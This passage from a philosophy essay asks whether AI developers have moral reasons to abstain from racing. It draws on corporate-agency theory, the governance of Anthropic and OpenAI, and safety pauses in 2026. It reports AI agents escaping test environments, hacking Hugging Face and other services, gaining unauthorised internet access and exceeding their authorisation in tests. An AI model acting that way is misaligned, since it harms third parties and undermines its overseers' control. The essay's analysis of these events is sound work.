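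List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that a firm can be an agent. On his definition, an agent has beliefs about how things are, goals, and the capacity to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, and even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting it. List quotes Anthony Quinton, who thought that describing a group's beliefs is always an indirect way of describing its members' beliefs. On Quinton's view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that most workers are, and talk of a company's reasons would likewise be only a manner of speaking. List agrees with Quinton about the working class, but only because it is too loosely organised to be an agent.

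### Three directors and a vote

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit used a voting paradox to argue that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose A's three directors have adopted a rule that A will stop if the risk is unacceptable and stopping would slow its rivals, and will otherwise carry on.

| | Is the risk unacceptable? | Would stopping slow rivals? | Should A stop? |
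|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority isn't. It accepts both conditions for stopping and rejects stopping.

If the directors vote only on the last question, A carries on but can't explain why. It can't say that the risk is acceptable or that stopping would change nothing, because a majority of the board rejects each claim. Only one director in three holds the view that a spokesman would be giving if he defended A with the no-difference argument.

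If they vote on the two conditions and apply the rule, A stops, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent answers if it allows any combination of individually consistent opinions, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. To be consistent, a company may therefore have to adopt a judgement that most of its directors reject.

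Suppose A adds a third condition for stopping, that it could survive doing so, and each of the three directors rejects a different condition. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so A stops, although no director thinks it should. If the decision to stop is anyone's judgement, it is therefore A's. An organisation whose procedures let it form and act on such judgements is a group agent.

A still doesn't have a mind. Its judgement depends entirely on the directors' votes and the rule they adopted, and they can manipulate it. In the original case, director 2 doesn't want A to stop. If he expects the board to vote on the conditions, he can vote dishonestly that the risk is acceptable. Director 3 sincerely agrees, so that becomes A's official view and A carries on, although again only one director believes the risk is acceptable.

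### From acting to being responsible

Responsibility must require more than agency, because a thermostat can count as a simple agent but has no moral reason to keep anyone warm. List gives three conditions that he treats as jointly sufficient for responsibility, close to the ones he and Pettit proposed in 2011. The agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and be guided by those judgements. It must also have the information needed to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it, and enough freedom and control to choose.

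A seems to meet these conditions. Its directors can discuss whether taking the risk is wrong and act on their conclusion. If its engineers have alarming test results that the directors haven't read, A still has reasonable access to the information, so keeping the board ignorant doesn't excuse the company. Pressure from B makes stopping harder, but A still controls its own computers.

Pettit reaches the same conclusion in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* by arguing that corporations are conversable agents and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. A conversable agent is, roughly, one that people can reason with. It can give its reasons, make commitments and respond when someone points out that it has broken them. Companies do all of these things constantly.

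*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) objects that List and Pettit's model of agency describes only how beliefs and desires lead to action, and leaves out deliberation and norms. List's first condition for responsibility is meant to fill this gap, but the voting paradox doesn't help to show that a company meets it, because a board could produce the same pattern of votes when choosing a carpet.

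John Ladd raised a deeper difficulty in 1970 by comparing formal organisations to games, in which only certain things count as reasons. In chess, for example, kindness is not a reason to spare a bishop. Ladd thought that, similarly, only what serves an organisation's goals can count as a reason within it, and that it is therefore a mistake to expect moral integrity from an organisation.

But a company's members can change its goals, and some companies have moral goals from the start. Unlike a chess player, who can't change the rules during a game, A's directors can ask at any meeting whether A should pursue its present goals. It would also be odd if a company had moral reasons only when its charter mentioned them, since the companies that cared least about morality would then be exempt.

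### Only people act

In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do*, his 1983 reply to French, Manuel Velasquez argues that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if the agent formed the intention and carried it out with its own body. A company acts only through the bodies of people who have minds of their own. He concludes that we should blame those people, who may escape blame if we blame the company instead.

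Defenders of corporate responsibility often reply with cases in which no individual is suitable to blame. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. If the company can't be blamed, most of the blame seems to fall on no one.

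In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* (2017), John Hasnas rejects the idea that we need corporate responsibility to make up for missing blame, since he doesn't think any is missing. List concedes part of this. The fact that blaming only individuals leaves undesirable gaps doesn't show that a company is to blame. If pedestrians converge in a way nobody could have foreseen and cause a stampede, and nobody has been careless, no one is to blame. The ferry company differs from the crowd because it had procedures for running ships and could have improved them.

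Hasnas also objects to punishing companies because the punishment falls on shareholders and employees who may have done nothing wrong. This is a serious objection to some fines, but it concerns how to respond to a wrong, not what reasons the company had beforehand. It also matters less in A's case, since no fine could be collected after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

In a doctoral thesis, Salviato takes a position closer to Velasquez's. Salviato argues that companies lack autonomy and so are not blameworthy, and distinguishes individuals' responsibility for direct involvement in a wrong from their responsibility for the corporate structure. This distinction suits A's voting rule. If the rule makes A carry on when it should stop, the directors who adopted it bear some responsibility, even if each of them voted honestly.

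If the sceptics are right that all of A's moral reasons are really its directors' reasons, the no-difference argument can be used in cases where it was previously unsound. Suppose A would save many lives by stopping, but its board of seven votes unanimously to build. Each director can truthfully say that A would have built even if she had voted against it. Premise (1) is therefore true of each director's vote, although it is false of the board's decision. Anyone who thinks that only people have moral reasons, and that only differences to the outcome matter, has to say that none of the seven had a moral reason to vote against building.

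The sceptics can avoid this by rejecting premise (2), perhaps by arguing that each vote is a cause of the decision because it belongs to a set of four votes sufficient for it. They can also say that each director had a reason to try to persuade the others. But if only differences to the outcome matter, a director whose colleagues will not listen lacks that reason too. It is simpler to say that the board had a reason to stop and ignored it.

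### Which reasons need a mind

The reasons to stop don't all require the same things of A. Causing harm doesn't require a mind, since a fire can do it, but a fire has no reasons to act or abstain. The catastrophe can give A a reason not to build only if A can recognize the risk and change course because of it. A company can do this if it has a safety team and a board that acts on the team's reports. The people who never agreed to the risk also have a complaint about what A does to them, whether or not A has an inner life.

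A company must meet slightly stronger conditions to have reasons not to take part in a wrong. Kutz's account of complicity requires an intention to do one's part, and on French's account of corporate decision structures, A could have that intention if its board approved a joint campaign with B. Other accounts require only a knowing contribution, so they depend on what a company knows. If one team at A knows that B copies A's models and another team knows that B has no safeguards, perhaps nobody at A knows that A is helping B to do something reckless. List's condition of reasonable access helps here too, because A could have asked both teams.

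Reasons of policy and fairness apply well to companies. In the village with the drought, a hotel that secretly watered its lawn would be taking advantage of its neighbours just as much as the man who watered his garden at night. A company can also publish a rule, let inspectors check whether it complies, and bind future managers to it. It may be easier to tell whether A and B reason alike than whether two people do, since some of a company's reasoning is in writing, though that reasoning could change if either company replaced its board.

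A company can have expressive reasons to abstain even though it has no feelings, because an act can express an attitude that nobody feels, as Bonhoeffer's salute did. A town council that bars one family from the swimming pool insults them, even if no councillor feels any ill will towards them. In the same way, A can treat people's lives as something it may risk for a product without feeling contempt for anybody.

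Expressive reasons lose some of their appeal, however, when the agent is a company. The neighbour who went to a stranger's burial had a reason to go partly because his death mattered to her. If a company sends a wreath, the family may be touched, or they may suspect that it was a routine gesture. A public refusal to race would mean more if people at A plainly cared about the danger, but it would still count as A's refusal even if some of the directors had other reasons for voting for it.

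Integrity is the hardest reason to apply to A, since a company can change its purpose by a vote without any inner conflict. The reason that remains is A's special responsibility for what comes from its own projects. This requires only that some projects belong to A, and the voting paradox gives some support to the idea that a decision can belong to A.

### Guilt without feeling

Feelings may also be necessary because we expect a responsible agent to be capable of guilt. Someone who understood that she had done wrong but was never moved by it would seem to be missing something. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess address this worry in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), arguing that companies can have states equivalent to guilt and indignation. On their view, a state is equivalent to guilt if it plays the same role, which includes recognising that one has done wrong and being disposed to apologise,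 make amends and act differently. A company can have such a state without any sensation of guilt.

Suppose A released a system recklessly, nothing went wrong, and A later concluded that it shouldn't have taken the risk. In one case, it publishes an apology drafted by its publicists and keeps the same release rules. In another, it tells the public what it did, gives its safety team a veto and turns down a profitable release the following year because the tests are unfinished. A has anything like guilt only in the second case, and we can tell the two cases apart without knowing how anybody at A felt.

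If guilt has to hurt, as a critic will say, then companies can't feel it, and perhaps some forms of blame are out of place. But this is a much stronger objection to blaming A the way we blame people than to the claim that A has a reason to stop. A man who can no longer feel painful emotions after a brain injury may still have a reason not to poison his neighbour, as long as he can understand that it is wrong and be guided by that.

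### Replacing the person who stops

Even if A has a moral reason to stop, someone has to give the order. Suppose A's chief executive cancels the training run because of the 10% risk, but the board disagrees, dismisses her and appoints a successor who restarts it. Her order delays A by only a few days, so she is in much the same position as George, whose job would have gone to a keener chemist if he had refused it.

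A's chief executive can argue that her own refusal would make no difference, but the board can't make that argument about A. If a new chief executive finishes what the old one abandoned, A has still done the dangerous thing, whereas if B finishes because A stopped, another company has done it. A company can't excuse itself by saying that its leaders would lose their jobs if they stopped, because the company itself would be firing them.

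The chief executive may also be harder to replace than the board members who can legally dismiss her. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A board that ordered a stop against the wishes of a popular chief executive might have the same trouble.

### What the law lets directors do

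Company leaders sometimes suggest that shareholders would not allow them to stop developing an AI system. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts usually defer to a business decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. Directors of an ordinary company could therefore defend stopping by arguing that the system might ruin the company or cause a catastrophe that killed everyone, including the shareholders.

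Directors would have a weaker legal defense if they admitted that stopping was bad for shareholders and stopped anyway. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had justified as a way to protect the site's public-spirited culture rather than its value to shareholders. The law is also stricter when a company is for sale. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing an offer as high as Elon Musk's, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company.

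Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which have more freedom than ordinary corporations to weigh other interests against profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors could defend either a costly stop or continued building on these grounds, since the purpose includes developing AI.

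The eight billion people at risk can't enforce this duty. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Courts also defer to the directors' judgement in these suits. The law therefore often permits a public benefit corporation to stop without requiring it to.

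OpenAI has another layer of control, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business since the restructuring in October 2025. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. On paper, this gives the foundation a strong power to abstain, regardless of how many shares it owns. But when the arrangement began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling their own decisions.

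### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The new shareholders have very little formal power to oppose a decision to stop. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Another belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors and whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

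The trust's majority depends on a director it can't choose alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust chooses three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but can't appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. If the trust's three directors supported a stop and the three directors elected by other shareholders opposed it, the fourth director's vote would decide.

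The trust also cannot order the company to stop. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to act. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it better designed for good governance than for AI safety.

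If the founders wanted to stop and the trust agreed, however, public shareholders couldn't outvote them. Anthropic also warned buyers that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. The company would therefore struggle to claim that its shareholders would force it to continue. But this depends on the founders agreeing and staying. If most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

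The listing made one kind of lawsuit easier to bring. Before it, shareholders needed to own 2% of the company to sue over how the directors balanced their duties. Afterward, $2 million in shares was enough, which is a millionth of the roughly $2 trillion that Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. An investor who thought a pause too costly could sue, and so could one who thought the company was neglecting the public, though neither would win easily.

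On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Zvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own. The promise is consistent with this reading if Anthropic would delay a system it thought unsafe but wouldn't slow down merely to give the industry more time. Neither the trust nor the founders' share determines which delays are of the first kind.

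The company's contracts may restrict it more than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the roughly $79 billion it expected from the offering, total about $211 billion. That is about three times the first year's payments but less than a quarter of the full commitment.

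Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for several months, especially if it kept selling its existing models. Stopping for good would probably mean renegotiating the contracts or finding other uses for the computers, and that cost could outweigh a weak reason to stop. But Anthropic chose to sign the contracts while warning that it might one day have to stop, so it can't blame the whole cost on its rivals.

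## Decisions to train, release and withhold in 2026

In the hypothetical case, A either builds its system or stops for good. Real developers have more options. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted training, withheld models from customers and refused particular uses, usually with a published explanation. Whether such a company had a moral reason to abstain depends partly on whether it was abstaining from training a model, releasing it or allowing a particular use.

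### Training, internal use, release and open weights

A trained model consists of *weights*, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A developer can use a new model internally, for example to write code for the next one. The developer can also sell access while keeping the weights on its own computers, or publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model without supervision.

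| Step | Can the developer undo it? | What can rivals copy? | Who bears the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, unless the model has escaped or someone has stolen it | Very little without theft | Anyone whose systems the model can reach |
| Internal use | It can stop, but it keeps what it has learned | Very little without theft | The same people, and everyone if the work leads to a more dangerous successor |
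| Selling access | Mostly, by switching the model off | The model's outputs, and the knowledge that such a model is possible | Customers, and anyone they use the model against |
| Publishing weights | No | The whole model | Everyone, with no way to block a dangerous user |

A model can endanger people before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, so the taxi passengers' complaint about consent can also arise before release.

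Withholding a model is not much of an abstention if the developer uses it to build the next one and the danger comes from that successor. If A keeps its best model secret and uses it this way, B has less to copy than if A had sold access. But A also moves faster, and the public bears the danger without getting the product.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back, whereas a company that sells access can switch the model off. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, because it wanted to run more safety tests first (Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, another model with public weights, the same week. Once somebody has published an equally dangerous model, the next publisher knows that such a model is already available. A developer that publishes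 first can only predict that a rival will do the same, and it cannot correct its mistake if the rival holds back. A forecast about rivals would therefore have to be much more certain to excuse publishing weights than to excuse selling access.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules both take their rivals' conduct into account. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the clause that explains the change. It warns that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

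When Anthropic is clearly ahead, the policy still requires it to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead. If A followed this rule, it would pause for up to four months and then build, even if the risk was still 10%. The pause would delay the first dangerous system, so the rule is right to require it. Once B has caught up, however, the rule lets A build because B is ready to, even though the people who never agreed to the risk still have the same complaint.

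OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would have to confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment. The adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

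The condition about overall risk is close to premise (2) written as company policy, because under it, a weaker safeguard is a problem only if it makes a difference. Much then depends on the word "meaningfully". A rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of catastrophe would mean millions of expected deaths, though it may not sound meaningful. The condition about staying more protective is closer to the lesser-evil argument. If A and B both kept to it, neither could lead the other to weaken its safeguards, because neither could go below the other. But if C had no such rule, it could lead both of them to weaken their safeguards to a level just above its own.

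Neither company behaved afterwards as though pausing alone were pointless. By the end of 2026, both had interrupted training while rivals carried on.

### The Pentagon contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon resembles George's choice about the chemistry job. According to Fudan University, Anthropic launched models for national security customers in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract in July, and its model Claude was the first frontier model the American government authorised for classified networks. Anthropic still ruled out two uses of Claude, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after.

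OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard, but Altman said that the agreement still prohibited mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those limits are as firm as Anthropic's, OpenAI took over the customer without taking over the uses that Anthropic had refused. If they are looser, OpenAI may have taken over those uses too. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the work is classified. Anthropic's refusal had just made the two limits a public issue, so it may also have affected OpenAI's terms.

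Even if OpenAI fully replaced Anthropic, so that Anthropic's refusal spared nobody from surveillance, Anthropic still had a reason to refuse. Complicity explains that reason better than it explains why A should leave the race. If Anthropic sold, the government would do the spying and Anthropic would supply the means, which is the position of Gardner's arms dealer. Gardner wouldn't let Anthropic offset its own sale against the one OpenAI would make. On Lepora and Goodin's account, Anthropic would be knowingly contributing to a wrong, assuming mass surveillance is wrong.

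Anthropic also had an expressive reason, because it could refuse in public and at some loss to itself. Fudan University takes a more cynical view and describes the limits as part of a "carefully constructed protective layer" around Anthropic's military business. Refusing all military work would have sent a clearer message, but a partial refusal can also show sincerity, as when an army doctor refuses to help with torture but stays in the army.

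### Pauses after the Hugging Face attack

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The company wanted to make its research environments harder to escape from and to extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run while smaller ones continued, and restarted that run on 28 August, as OpenAI reported the following month.

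In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, and The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

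The no-difference argument doesn't apply to these pauses, because harm of this kind comes from one company's carelessness. If OpenAI's agents hadn't broken into Hugging Face, there is no reason to think that Google's would have done so instead. The likely consequences of carrying on therefore gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to pause. But OpenAI meant to go on racing once it had made the repairs, so we can learn little from the pauses about whether a developer should leave the race.

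Anthropic announced a partial pause of its own around the end of August. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic's own models had taken unauthorised actions during tests, which would explain the pause even if OpenAI had never paused.

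During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. We would expect these launches if premise (1) were true, but they are weak evidence for it because both companies must have trained the models well before the pause began. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the August pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

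### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI shelved

On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow the release of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its models for that reason. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Two days later, it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests.

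Even if a rival would have released an equally capable model a few months later, withholding Astra could still have helped, because companies could have used those months to repair their software. Releasing it first to selected organisations may have some of the same benefit, if they use it to find flaws before attackers do.

OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who switches from Sol to Astra may therefore see the model misbehave less often, but a more capable model can do more damage each time. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol and did three times as much damage each time, the expected harm would rise by half. Better alignment is a good reason to prefer Astra to a less aligned model of equal capability, but it doesn't show that releasing Astra reduces the danger.

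Reuters reported on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Anthropic continued releasing models, launching Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

A customer who wanted something newer than Astra could therefore buy it from a competitor. OpenAI had found that its own model might exceed its instructions, but a customer who bought Anthropic's model instead would face that danger only if that model had a similar fault. So a company that says others would have launched something anyway still has to show that their product would have been equally dangerous.

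Shelving a release gives outsiders less protection. If OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, the model could still exceed its instructions, much as other OpenAI models had in July.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei's essay of 12 September was about the speed of the whole industry. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, attributes Amodei's change of mind to AI systems having begun to help build their successors and to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

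In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. He said the company needed the time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

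The risk of complicity is a good reason for a company to have security in place for a model's weights before training it. A thief who copies the weights gets everything he would have got if the company had published them. If he then does something terrible with the model, a company that knew its security was poor has helped him do it.

Some people doubt that anything stopped. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a run "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries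 legal risk. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is more than six weeks ahead, the next generation of models will arrive six weeks later than it would have. If its lead is shorter, a rival may reach that generation first, and the delay will mainly change which company leads. Six weeks would also be a tiny part of the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks it would take to make the risk very small. He thinks the United States could manage such a long slowdown only with international agreement.

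Anthropic also made a smaller promise that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

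Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the promise. He compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he needs to stop the car. Six more generations of Claude, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, would mean only twelve weeks of waiting in total, at 14 days each.

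These critics say the effect is too small, and premise (1) requires it to be zero. But the 37-day estimate depends on how close the rivals are. If a rival that didn't wait were a week behind Anthropic, the delay to the first superintelligent system would probably be much shorter.

Amodei's main argument for staying in the race is hard to combine with the no-difference argument. He says Anthropic wants other companies to copy good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and denies that its plan is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

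If rivals respond so readily to what Anthropic does, it can't assume that they would ignore a decision to stop. Amodei could reply that companies copy practices that help them recruit, and that stopping wouldn't help them do so. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on which examples rivals will follow, and Anthropic has never tried stopping. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race too. He considers even its best practices badly inadequate.

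### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's Part 2 appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text.

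OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than let people lose control over the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It thinks every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment, but it doesn't appear to make its own conditional on theirs. Taken literally, the commitment is incompatible with the no-difference argument, because OpenAI would have to abstain even if a rival were about to surrender that control anyway. It also contrasts with the Preparedness Framework clause that lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards in response to a rival. A company can consistently hold both positions if it compromises on ordinary safeguards but never on human control.

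Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers. The proposal also gives governments no specific role, though OpenAI had said in June that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

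The memo commits OpenAI to publishing its own perplexity figures, which are commercially sensitive, but to giving up very little else until someone sets a limit that one of its models would reach. For now, OpenAI is more like a developer that keeps building while it warns the public than one that refuses to build.

### What the rivals did next

The order of events in these months doesn't show that each company's restraint prompted the next company's. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and could have led each to slow down independently. OpenAI's memo came out hours after Part 2, but Pachocki had presented the idea on 22 November, eight days earlier.

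The best evidence that one company influenced another is that Altman promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators after Anthropic made it in September. However, Zvi says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Google provides better evidence for premise (1). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released four new Gemini models in the preceding months. The interview appeared on 29 November (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*), so he wasn't replying to Part 2, but Amodei's first essay had been out for more than two months. Kavukcuoglu took over in August from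 Demis Hassabis, who had said in January that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. A position like that can disappear when the chief executive leaves, unless the company has formally adopted it.

Anthropic's experience with its model Mythos also suggests that rivals don't wait. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. But rivals could have caught up in capability without creating the same danger, so this is not yet evidence that holding Mythos back made no difference.

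None of these companies has stopped for good while in the lead, as A does in the invented case. The training pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and the companies always meant to resume. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. According to Lawfare, this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow. The failed appeal is good evidence that developers don't pause when outsiders ask them to, but no leading company paused first to test whether the others would follow. The record therefore supports the forecast that rivals carry on during a short pause, but leaves open what they would do if a leader stopped permanently.

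The table rates how strong a reason each kind of account gives for abstaining in each case. Other considerations can still outweigh a strong reason. Where expected consequences alone give a strong reason to abstain, premise (1) is false, and that is enough to reject the no-difference argument.

| What the company would abstain from | Expected consequences | Causing or aiding harm | Expression | Integrity and consent | Policy and fairness |
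|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building without adequate safeguards because rivals will (the 2025 and 2026 rules) | Uncertain, and could favour building | Strong | Strong if the race is wrong | Strong | Strong, since each exception invites another |
| Supplying the Pentagon without Anthropic's two limits | Weak if a rival would supply the same thing | Strong, as an accomplice | Strong | Strong | Moderate, since a joint refusal would be effective |
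| Training in environments that models can escape from (OpenAI, August and September) | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong, since outsiders never agreed | Weak |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra | Uncertain, given its safeguards | Moderate, if attackers get past the safeguards | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Starting Anthropic's pre-training run in November | Moderate, mainly because of theft | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, since few others were holding back |
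| Building superintelligence that people can't control (OpenAI's memo) | Depends on what rivals would do | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong, especially once others agree |

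## Employees who stay and employees who resign

Every developer's decision to train or release a model depends on employees who could refuse to carry it out. Suppose Ruth works on pre-training at A and thinks A shouldn't build its system. If she resigns, A will hire another engineer, just as B will finish if A stops. She can therefore use the no-difference argument too, and it could hold for her even if it fails for A. If A's stopping would end the race, A has a strong reason to stop, but Ruth's resignation still won't make A stop.

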